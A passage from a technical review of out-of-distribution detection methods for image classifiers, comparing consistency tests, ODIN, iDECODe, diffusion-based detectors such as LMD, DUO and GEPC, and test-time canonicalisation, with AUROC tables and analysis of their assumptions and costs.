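These experiments used small images and old networks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested a consistency score on four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The score is the average of two Jensen–Shannon divergences. One compares the softmax values on the original image with those on its mirror image, and the other compares them with those on a central crop that keeps 90% of the width and height and is enlarged to the original size.

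They used two sets of unfamiliar images with classes close to those of ImageNet (SSB-Hard and NINCO) and three with more distant content. Averaging their results over the four networks gives these AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 0.728 | 0.678 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.817 | 0.799 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.903 | 0.859 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.869 | 0.802 |
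| Textures (far) | 0.848 | 0.795 |

Softmax confidence did better than the consistency score in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and image set. The exception was ViT-B/16 on NINCO, where the result was 0.809 for the consistency score and 0.781 for softmax confidence. The averages, which give near and far images equal weight, were 0.823 for softmax confidence and 0.779 for the consistency score.

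The consistency score did slightly better than softmax confidence on one measure. When Gursoy and Mansard set the thresholds to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the consistency score also rejected 57% of the familiar ones, and softmax confidence rejected 58%. Either rate would be too high for most uses.

Comparing the full outputs worked much better than comparing only the predicted classes, which gave an average AUROC of 0.627. Even on familiar images, mirroring changed the predicted class 3% to 10% of the time, depending on the network, and cropping changed it 5% to 14% of the time. Condition (A) therefore doesn't hold exactly, even for these mild transformations.

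TriScore combines the consistency score with an energy score and a boundary score. The energy score subtracts each class's average from its logit, then takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, so it reflects the total evidence for the known classes. The boundary score estimates the smallest change in the network's late features that would remove the top class's lead over its closest rivals. TriScore standardises all three scores using only familiar images, and for each input it gives more weight to the scores that are unusually high.

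| Scores used | Unfamiliar images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.790 | 0.554 |
| Energy | 0.808 | 0.610 |
| Energy and consistency | 0.815 | 0.613 |
| Boundary | 0.768 | 0.632 |
| Boundary and consistency | 0.783 | 0.611 |
| Energy and boundary | 0.819 | 0.640 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.829 | 0.619 |
| All three, adjusted weights | 0.827 | 0.658 |

Adding consistency improved every result on unfamiliar images, but only by 0.007 to 0.015. On attacked images, it barely changed the energy score's result and lowered the other two, unless TriScore adjusted the weights for each image. This is surprising because consistency tests usually do best on attacks. But the attacked images were difficult for every method, and none of the 16 detectors averaged above 0.73 on any network.

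The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives different values for what appear to be the same scores. There, consistency alone has an AUROC of 0.612 on attacked images instead of 0.554, and the boundary score alone reaches 0.835 on unfamiliar images, better than the complete detector. Gursoy and Mansard don't explain why the values differ.

The correlation between the boundary and consistency scores helps explain the small gain. On familiar images, their rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.89. An image whose top class has only a small lead also tends to give unstable outputs, so transforming it adds little information to the original output. Kalita and Singh found the same for ordinary errors. On unfamiliar images, seven of the 15 other methods ranked ahead of TriScore overall, and the best of them averaged 0.871.

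### Training the detector on unfamiliar images

A detector that has seen some unfamiliar images usually does better on others. Lust and Condurache trained GIT for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on three different collections:

| Test images | Trained on ordinary errors | Trained on fast gradient sign attacks | Trained on all eleven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.467 | 0.739 | 0.813 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.889 |
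| LSUN | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.911 |

The eleven sets include house numbers, TinyImageNet and LSUN, so the last column shows how well GIT recognises new images from sources used in its training. Bahat and Shakhnarovich ran a more demanding experiment, in which they trained their detector on CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar content and tested it on house numbers. The detector raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.898. When they trained it on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.818 to 0.860. The improvements were smaller for the adversarially trained classifier, at 0.012 and 0.028.

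The additional training did not change the transformations, so they moved no more images back into the generalisation region. The classifier's responses must already have contained information about unfamiliarity that the detector had not learned to use. The explanation that the transformations were "unable to shift the data point back" therefore accounts for at most part of GIT's poor results.

The Mahalanobis detector's results are further evidence that the training examples matter. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUROC was 0.107 on TinyImageNet and 0.117 on LSUN. These values are far below the 0.5 expected from a detector with no information, and reversing the ranking would raise them to 0.893 and 0.883. The detector had learned to combine the distances by training on attacked images, which it detected barely better than chance, and it evidently combined them the wrong way round for unfamiliar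 photographs. Lust and Condurache attribute the low scores to the DenseNet's many connections between distant layers. But when Lee and colleagues tested the detector on the same pretrained network, it beat the best earlier method in every out-of-distribution test.

A variant of GradNorm gave similar results. GradNorm usually produces a single number for each image, so there is almost nothing to train. Lust and Condurache also built a version that uses the gradients of all layers and learns their weights from fast gradient sign attacks. On those attacks, AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.861. It fell from 0.953 to 0.736 on TinyImageNet and from 0.970 to 0.737 on LSUN, but rose from 0.848 to 0.909 on house numbers. Both the layers and the training changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training, but it does show that a detector can get better at detecting attacks while getting worse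 at detecting some unfamiliar images.

Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. GIT was trained on house numbers but reached only 0.813 on them, compared with about 0.97 on noisy images. The ordinary form of GradNorm did better on the same network without being trained on any house numbers. But GIT used one set of weights for eleven kinds of input, so a detector trained only on house numbers might do better.

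### An experiment to separate the two explanations

GIT's weakness on out-of-distribution images thus has two possible explanations. Either the transformations fail to restore the images, or a detector trained only on attacks misclassifies the responses. Poor results alone can't distinguish between the two, and Lust and Condurache did not measure where the transformed images end up.

When the true label is known, one can measure this by running the classifier on transformed copies of every misclassified image and recording whether any copy is classified correctly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, suitable inputs would be noisy CIFAR-10 images and STL-10 images from the nine classes that the two datasets share. House numbers would serve as a comparison, since they have no correct CIFAR-10 label for a transformation to recover. Some copies will be classified correctly by luck, and a transformation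 that doesn't tend to clean the image, such as mirroring, could help estimate how often this happens.

The second step would be to train the same detector twice, once on fast gradient sign attacks alone and once on these attacks plus unfamiliar images from a source such as LSUN. If restoration matters, both versions should detect restored errors more often than unrestored ones. If the training examples are the problem, the second version should detect many more unrestored errors, and the difference in detection rates between restored and unrestored errors should shrink. The comparison should match images by their original softmax confidence, because errors near the decision boundary are probably easier both to restore and to detect.

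A third detector should be trained the same way but use only the gradients of the original image. GIT already has an identity stream that uses these gradients, but Lust and Condurache report results without the transformations only for object detection, not for classification. If this detector did as well on house numbers as the full detector, the transformations would add nothing there, regardless of the training examples.

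### How much depends on the classifier

Even a clear result for one CIFAR-10 network might not hold for others. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 design and differed only in their training. The unfamiliar images fell into four groups: classes close to ImageNet's, more distant classes, extreme cases such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failures.

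The group of images explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of classifier and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near classes, which are hard for all detectors, the pairing's share rose to 33%. No detector was best on every classifier. SCALE, which rescales the network's features, had the best average rank, but like several other leading methods, it performed best or nearly best with the original ResNet-50 training recipe. Newer recipes change the activation patterns it relies on.

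Average detection performance tended to rise with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and declined slightly among more accurate classifiers.

A detector's performance also depends on the type of network. In Gursoy and Mansard's experiments, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.816 on ResNet-50 but 0.405 on ViT-B/16, where it rated unfamiliar images as more trustworthy than familiar ones. GIT's published results cover only two network designs, with one trained classifier of each design per dataset, so its lead over another detector on one classifier is weak evidence that it would also do better on a different classifier.

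Krumpl and colleagues also measured whether detectors recognise unfamiliar images or just doubtful answers. They compared softmax confidence with KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers:

| Detector | Wrong against right answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar against correctly classified images | Unfamiliar against misclassified images |
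|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

They consider it a strength of GRAM that its results don't depend on whether the classifier was right about the familiar images. This is a weakness in a detector of the generalisation region, which should also reject misclassified familiar images. GRAM does no better than chance at finding them. Softmax confidence looks poor in the last column only because it ranks both misclassified familiar images and unfamiliar images low. A consistency test would probably show a similar pattern, since it also responds to doubtful answers.

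Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best type of detector depends on how far the unfamiliar images are from the familiar ones. They measured this distance with CLIP, a separate network that relates images to text, and sorted the images into near, middle and far groups. Simple scores based on the softmax values were best at detecting ordinary errors on both convolutional networks and transformers. For unfamiliar images on convolutional networks, scores based on the size of the logits worked best when the images were near, and scores based on the position of the features became more competitive when they were far. On transformers, the best scores for unfamiliar images mostly measured how badly a simplified model of the familiar features reproduces the new image's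 features.

They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a classifier using only its training data. Their method measures how tightly each class's features cluster and how well those features line up with the classifier's last-layer weights, then suggests about eight of the 22 detectors. It worked well when they developed it on one convolutional design and applied it to another. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random list of the same length.

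Neither benchmark includes a test that compares a classifier's answers before and after a transformation. Gursoy and Mansard provide the closest evidence of how such a test varies between classifiers. Their consistency score averaged 0.738 on ResNet-50 and 0.826 on RegNet with the same transformations and the same unfamiliar images.

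## Tests that use transformations without restoring the input

A transformation can help identify an unfamiliar image without restoring it if familiar images respond to the transformation in a recognisably different way. Several detectors rely on such differences. The novel-class proof doesn't apply to them because they don't need the transformed copy to lie inside the generalisation region. But most of them measure whether an image is familiar, and a classifier can also get familiar images wrong.

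### ODIN: a nudge towards the predicted class

Liang and colleagues measured softmax confidence as a baseline for their own detector, ODIN, which changes softmax confidence in two ways. It first divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000:

softmax value of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

At such a high temperature, the values are almost equal for every image, but the ranking of the images changes. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar photograph has logits of 10, 7 and 7. At the normal temperature of 1, the unfamiliar photograph has the higher confidence (0.91 against 0.88), because its top class is further ahead of its closest rival. At a temperature of 1,000, the dog photograph has the higher value (0.3347 against 0.3340), because the value now depends on the average lead over all rivals, which is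 6 for the dog photograph and 3 for the unfamiliar one. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real outputs. A dog resembles a cat but not a truck, so the lower logits of a dog photograph are spread out, while those of an unfamiliar image tend to be close together.

ODIN then nudges the image:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S)

Here S is the temperature-scaled confidence in the predicted class, and ∇ₓ log S gives how fast log S changes with each pixel value. The two minus signs cancel, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the confidence. ODIN runs the classifier on the changed image and accepts the original if the new confidence is above a threshold.

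Lust and Condurache reverse the direction of this step. Their survey describes the nudge as shifting the image away from its predicted class, and their GIT paper gives the formula x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓL), where L is the loss. Since the loss is −log S, replacing log S with L without changing a sign reverses the direction. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the same direction as the original.

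The direction matters because of how the confidence responds. For a small step,

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same confidence. Suppose both images have a confidence of 0.80 at a temperature of 1, the sums are 100 and 40, and ε is 0.0012. The nudge raises the familiar image's confidence to 0.90 and the unfamiliar one's to 0.84. A nudge in the opposite direction would lower them to 0.71 and 0.76, and the detector would then trust the unfamiliar image more.

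ODIN therefore reverses the premise of a consistency test, because the output changes more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It doesn't need to restore the input because the nudge only raises the classifier's score for the class it has already chosen, whether or not that class is right.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.953 | 0.991 |
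| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 0.704 | 0.907 |
| 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, DenseNet | The other 20 classes | 0.766 | 0.778 |

In the first test, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% setting fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. In the last test, where the new classes come from the same collection as the known ones, 81% were still accepted. The AUROCs don't show how much the nudge contributed. Liang and colleagues report that it helped considerably on most datasets, even at a high temperature, but according to the 2021 survey, the temperature is the more important of the two changes.

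ODIN doesn't retrain the classifier, but the original version uses unfamiliar images to choose T and ε. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar source for this, although they report that the choice of source made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses the step size ε without any unfamiliar images.

### Predicting the transformation

A network can be trained to predict whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees without anyone labeling the photographs by hand. To predict the angle for familiar photographs, it has to learn what they look like the right way up, and it usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. Its error can therefore measure unfamiliarity. The rotated copy doesn't need a correct class label, so the test can be applied even if the image belongs to a novel class.

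*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a detector with a limit on false alarms. Its network takes an image and a transformed copy and predicts the transformation. In the main experiments, each transformation combines a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, a change of scale by up to 20% and small shifts of the four corners. The error is the squared difference between the true and predicted parameters. For each new image, iDECODe draws several transformations at random and adds up the errors, since an unfamiliar image is less likely to behave like a familiar one under all of them.

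With CIFAR-10 as the familiar source, the AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | 1 transformation | 5 transformations | 20 transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.879 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| LSUN | 0.899 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.835 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

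Using more transformations helped in every case, but softmax confidence was still better on LSUN and CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence might have done even better with an ordinary classifier, because Kaur and colleagues trained theirs on fixed features from the transformation network.

The perfect result on Places365 is suspicious. LSUN also consists of scenes but was much harder to detect. With house numbers as the familiar source, iDECODe again scored 1.000 on Places365 but only 0.86 to 0.87 on the other four sets. The way the Places365 images were prepared, such as how they were resized, may have made them easy to detect.

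The same network also detected attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, with AUROCs between 0.950 and 0.966 for four kinds of attack. It was trained without adversarial examples and did not use the attacked classifier.

Kaur and colleagues describe a second version for classifiers trained on transformed copies. It is a consistency test that measures the squared distance between the classifier's outputs on the original and on the transformed copy. On sound recordings with parts of the time or frequency range blanked out, it averaged 0.601 with 20 transformations, compared with 0.553 for softmax confidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is weak on nearly even outputs, worked relatively poorly in their experiments.

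### A limit on false alarms

To turn the total error into a decision, iDECODe uses conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score among scores from familiar examples. Kaur and colleagues set aside k familiar images that the network did not train on and compute the total error for each, with freshly drawn transformations. For a new image, they compute

p = (number of these images with at least as large an error + 1) / (k + 1)

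and reject the image if p is below a chosen limit. Suppose k is 999 and 19 of the images have an error at least as large as the new one's. Then p is 20/1,000, or 0.02, and a detector with a limit of 0.05 rejects the image.

This detector rejects a familiar image with probability at most 5%, however badly the network predicts transformations. This follows from the ranking argument behind Kalita and Singh's stability certificate.

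The guarantee requires the new image and the set-aside images to be independent draws from the same source, so it no longer holds if the camera or lighting changes. The limit also applies to the false alarm rate averaged over possible choices of set-aside images, so a particular set can produce more false alarms than the limit. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments with sets of 1,000 images, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit on average.

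The guarantee also doesn't cover missed detections. A detector that gave each image a random number would satisfy the guarantee and catch almost nothing. With one transformation, the raw error and its conformal version both had an AUROC of 0.929 on house numbers, as expected, because converting errors to ranks hardly changes their order. The benefit of conformal prediction is that the threshold can be chosen without unfamiliar images.

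### Objects with no right way up

A network can't predict the rotation of an object that looks the same at every angle, such as a plate seen from above. The best it can do is give each of the four angles a probability of 0.25, for a cross-entropy loss of ln 4, or 1.39. For an object whose angle is obvious, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. If the familiar images are plates, their losses are high, so a high loss hardly distinguishes unfamiliar images. The conformal threshold rises with the familiar images' losses, so the false alarm rate stays the same but the detector misses more unfamiliar images.

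Kaur and colleagues' experiments with a single familiar class seem to show this effect. They trained a network on one class at a time, treated all the others as unfamiliar and used five rotations per image. AUROC averaged 0.912 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 0.807 over the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, where it ranged from 0.599 to 0.983.

The paper identifies the groups only by number. If the numbers follow the dataset's usual order, the worst group is invertebrates such as crabs, snails and spiders, followed by insects (0.647) and food containers such as bowls and plates (0.654). The best is trees, which almost always appear upright. CSI, a detector that also learns to tell familiar images from strongly transformed copies, did much better on average (0.896), but invertebrates were its worst group too.

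Conversely, a network could recognise the angle of an unfamiliar scene from general clues, such as sky above ground, and the scene would then pass as familiar.

### Erasing and repainting

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little noise at a time, and it can also fill in missing parts of an existing picture. A model trained only on familiar images should fill gaps well in familiar pictures and badly in unfamiliar ones.

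*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a detector called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD). LMD divides the image into an 8-by-8 checkerboard, erases half the squares and has the diffusion model repaint them. It then measures the distance between the original and the repainted image. Because the repainting is partly random, LMD repeats this ten times, alternating between the two halves of the checkerboard, and takes the median distance.

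Like MagNet's rejection step, LMD compares the two images rather than a classifier's outputs for them, so the test is not harmed if the model turns part of a monkey into part of a cat.

Gap size involves the usual trade-off. If the model repainted the entire image, the result would be unrelated to the original, so even familiar images would change a lot. With one large gap in the centre, LMD did no better than chance at telling handwritten digits from Japanese characters, but it scored 0.984 with the checkerboard.

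The choice of distance matters even more. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar source, Liu and colleagues compared four:

| Distance | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference between pixels | 0.155 | 0.548 |
| Structural similarity | 0.329 | 0.624 |
| LPIPS, based on a network's features | 0.992 | 0.607 |
| SimCLRv2, based on another network's features | 0.970 | 0.713 |

The model repainted house numbers more accurately than images like those it was trained on when accuracy was measured pixel by pixel. LPIPS, a distance designed to approximate human judgements of similarity, gave nearly the opposite ranking. LMD uses LPIPS and had an average score of 0.907 over twelve pairs of datasets, but no distance worked well on CIFAR-100.

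Other detectors add noise instead of erasing squares. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one that reconstructs the image from several noise levels and combines the squared difference with LPIPS. Liu and colleagues got slightly worse results when they replaced erasing with noise at a single level, scoring 0.976 on house numbers and 0.600 on CIFAR-100.

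*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds the same weakness in five kinds of diffusion detector that work on pixels. All five detect house numbers well but do poorly on new classes that resemble the known ones, because the model has learned textures and backgrounds that the new and known classes share. The paper's own detector instead applies diffusion models to the features of several pretrained networks. It scored 0.951 on house numbers, slightly lower than the pixel detectors, and 0.942 on the similar classes of CIFAR-100, much higher than they did.

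### When unfamiliar images are easier to reconstruct

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) gives a general explanation of the 0.155 result as a formula. The formula splits the average difference in squared reconstruction error between unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts. The first part measures how wrong the model's noise removal is for the unfamiliar source, and it is never negative. The second measures how much harder it is to remove noise from the unfamiliar images than from the familiar ones, even for a model made for them, and it is negative if the unfamiliar images are easier.

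In a simplified example, each image is a single number. The familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector adds noise with the same standard deviation. Halving the noisy number is then the best way to remove the noise, and leaves an average squared error of 0.50. An unfamiliar source always produces 0.5. Halving is the wrong method for this source, but the average squared error is only 0.31, so the unfamiliar numbers look more familiar than the familiar ones. The best method for a constant source would have no error, which is 0.50 less than for the familiar numbers, and halving adds 0.31, for a net difference of −0.19. A better diffusion model would not help, because halving is already the best method for the familiar numbers.

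Plain images can have the same advantage over detailed ones. DUO therefore also changes the noisy image slightly in several random directions and measures how much the features inside the diffusion model change. It standardises this sensitivity and the reconstruction error using familiar images, then takes their weighted average.

Javid and colleagues measure the layer that best separates familiar images from rotated and upside-down copies of them. The copies serve as stand-ins, so their method, DUO, needs no real unfamiliar images. Compared with the best earlier method, DUO raised the average AUROC by about 0.06 and ran more than 30 times faster.

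### Consistent corrections

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) applies a consistency test to the diffusion model itself. Given a noisy image, the model outputs a correction for each pixel that would make the image more probable. If an image and its mirror image are about equally common in the training data, mirroring the image should also mirror the corrections.

GEPC adds noise to the image and computes the corrections. It then transforms the noisy image, computes the corrections again, transforms them back and measures the squared difference from the first set. It averages this difference over seven transformations (flips, rotations, one-pixel shifts and the identity) and several noise levels, and divides it by the size of the corrections. No classifier has to recognise the transformed image, and the model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

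The test relies on the model's imperfections. Training determines the corrections well only near the training images, so further away they may become inconsistent, but they don't have to. The test would be useless for a network that handled transformations with perfect consistency, as it is for a classifier that is invariant by construction. Rouzoumka and colleagues derive a lower bound on the difference far from the training data, but the bound can't hold for every network, so how well the test separates images has to be measured by experiment.

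One comparison of diffusion detectors used a single model trained on celebrity faces, even when the familiar images were of something else. One of the other detectors, MSMA, uses only the size of the corrections at several noise levels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average of nine pairs | Runs of the model per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.604 | 0.868 | 104 |
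| GEPC | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.908 | 16 |
| MSMA | 0.957 | 0.615 | 0.928 | 10 |

When the in-distribution images were faces, GEPC separated them perfectly from the other three datasets. But on average it did worse than MSMA, which is simpler and took fewer runs. All three methods did poorly on CIFAR-100.

GEPC also shows where in an image the inconsistency occurs. On radar images of the sea, the largest differences were on ships and their wakes, although the model had trained on ordinary photographs. Rouzoumka and colleagues expect the method to work less well on images without the assumed symmetries, such as those with a strong orientation. Anyone using it on such images would have to choose other transformations.

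### Searching for a familiar pose

Some out-of-distribution images can be restored. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) try many rotations, scalings and shears of an image, compute an out-of-distribution score for each version and classify the version with the lowest score. The scores that worked best were based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. The best search method was to try random transformations and then refine the most promising one, with computation limited to the equivalent of 60 runs of the classifier.

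The search can restore an image that shows a known class and differs from the training images only by a transformation the search covers. A photograph of a car lying on its side qualifies, but a cartoon of a car or a photograph of a monkey does not. The search could make an image of a novel class harder to reject, because it picks the pose that looks most like a known class. The benchmarks contain only known classes, so they don't show how often this would happen.

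On ImageNet objects rotated and placed on new backgrounds, the search raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 48.0% to 60.7%. Averaging the outputs over 16 rotations gave 54.9%. With a score based on the size of the logits, the search reached only 48.3%, so the method depends heavily on a good detector.

Training on transformed images works better where it is possible:

| Transformed test images | Search, no retraining | Training on transformed images |
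|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 89.8% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 56.1% | 82.1% |
| Sketches | 28.1% | 40.7% |
| Three-dimensional objects | 59.6% | 83.9% |

One reason for the errors is that a low score identifies a typical pose, which may not be the right one. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and the search has no basis for preferring either. But this ambiguity can't explain most of the gap on letters and digits, because a network designed to handle transformations classified 83.9% of the same images correctly. The score and the search must be responsible for much of the rest.

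The search also lowers accuracy on images that didn't need transforming, which violates condition (A). Lindner and colleagues therefore add two gates. The first runs the search only if the image's out-of-distribution score exceeds a threshold, and the second keeps the transformed version only if it scores lower than the original. The gates preserve most of the accuracy on normal images but skip some images that need transforming. They could also help with the inverted digits, but the first gate must detect unfamiliar images before the search begins, so canonicalisation can't replace a detector.

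### What each method requires

| Method | Additional training | Diffusion model | Unfamiliar examples | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | None | No | Yes, in the original version | Two runs of the classifier and one gradient |
| iDECODe | A network that predicts transformations | No | No | One run per transformation, usually 5 to 20 |
| LMD | None beyond the diffusion model | Yes | No | Ten reconstructions of many steps each |
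| DUO | None beyond the diffusion model | Yes | No | Much less than earlier diffusion methods of similar accuracy |
| GEPC | None beyond the diffusion model | Yes, possibly trained on other images | No | About 16 runs of the diffusion model |
| Canonicalisation | None | No | Transformed familiar images, to set the gate | Equivalent to about 60 runs of the classifier |

ODIN is the easiest to add to an existing classifier. LMD is the hardest to use in real time, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, although faster ways of running diffusion models would help. Canonicalisation gets its best scores only when it stores features of the training images.

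A method that needs no unfamiliar examples still relies on assumptions about what will be unfamiliar. In iDECODe, the assumption is that familiar objects have a recognisable orientation, and in GEPC it is that familiar images have certain symmetries. LMD needs a distance suited to the difference it has to detect. The pixel-based distance would have ranked house numbers almost exactly the wrong way round, and no one could have noticed this without unfamiliar images to test on.

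The methods also differ in whether they use the classifier. ODIN uses the classifier's confidence, so it can respond to some ordinary errors as well as to unfamiliar images. The diffusion detectors and the main version of iDECODe never run the classifier, so one detector can serve several classifiers trained on the same images. But it gives an image the same score whether a particular classifier gets it right or wrong, so finding a classifier's errors on familiar images requires a second test.
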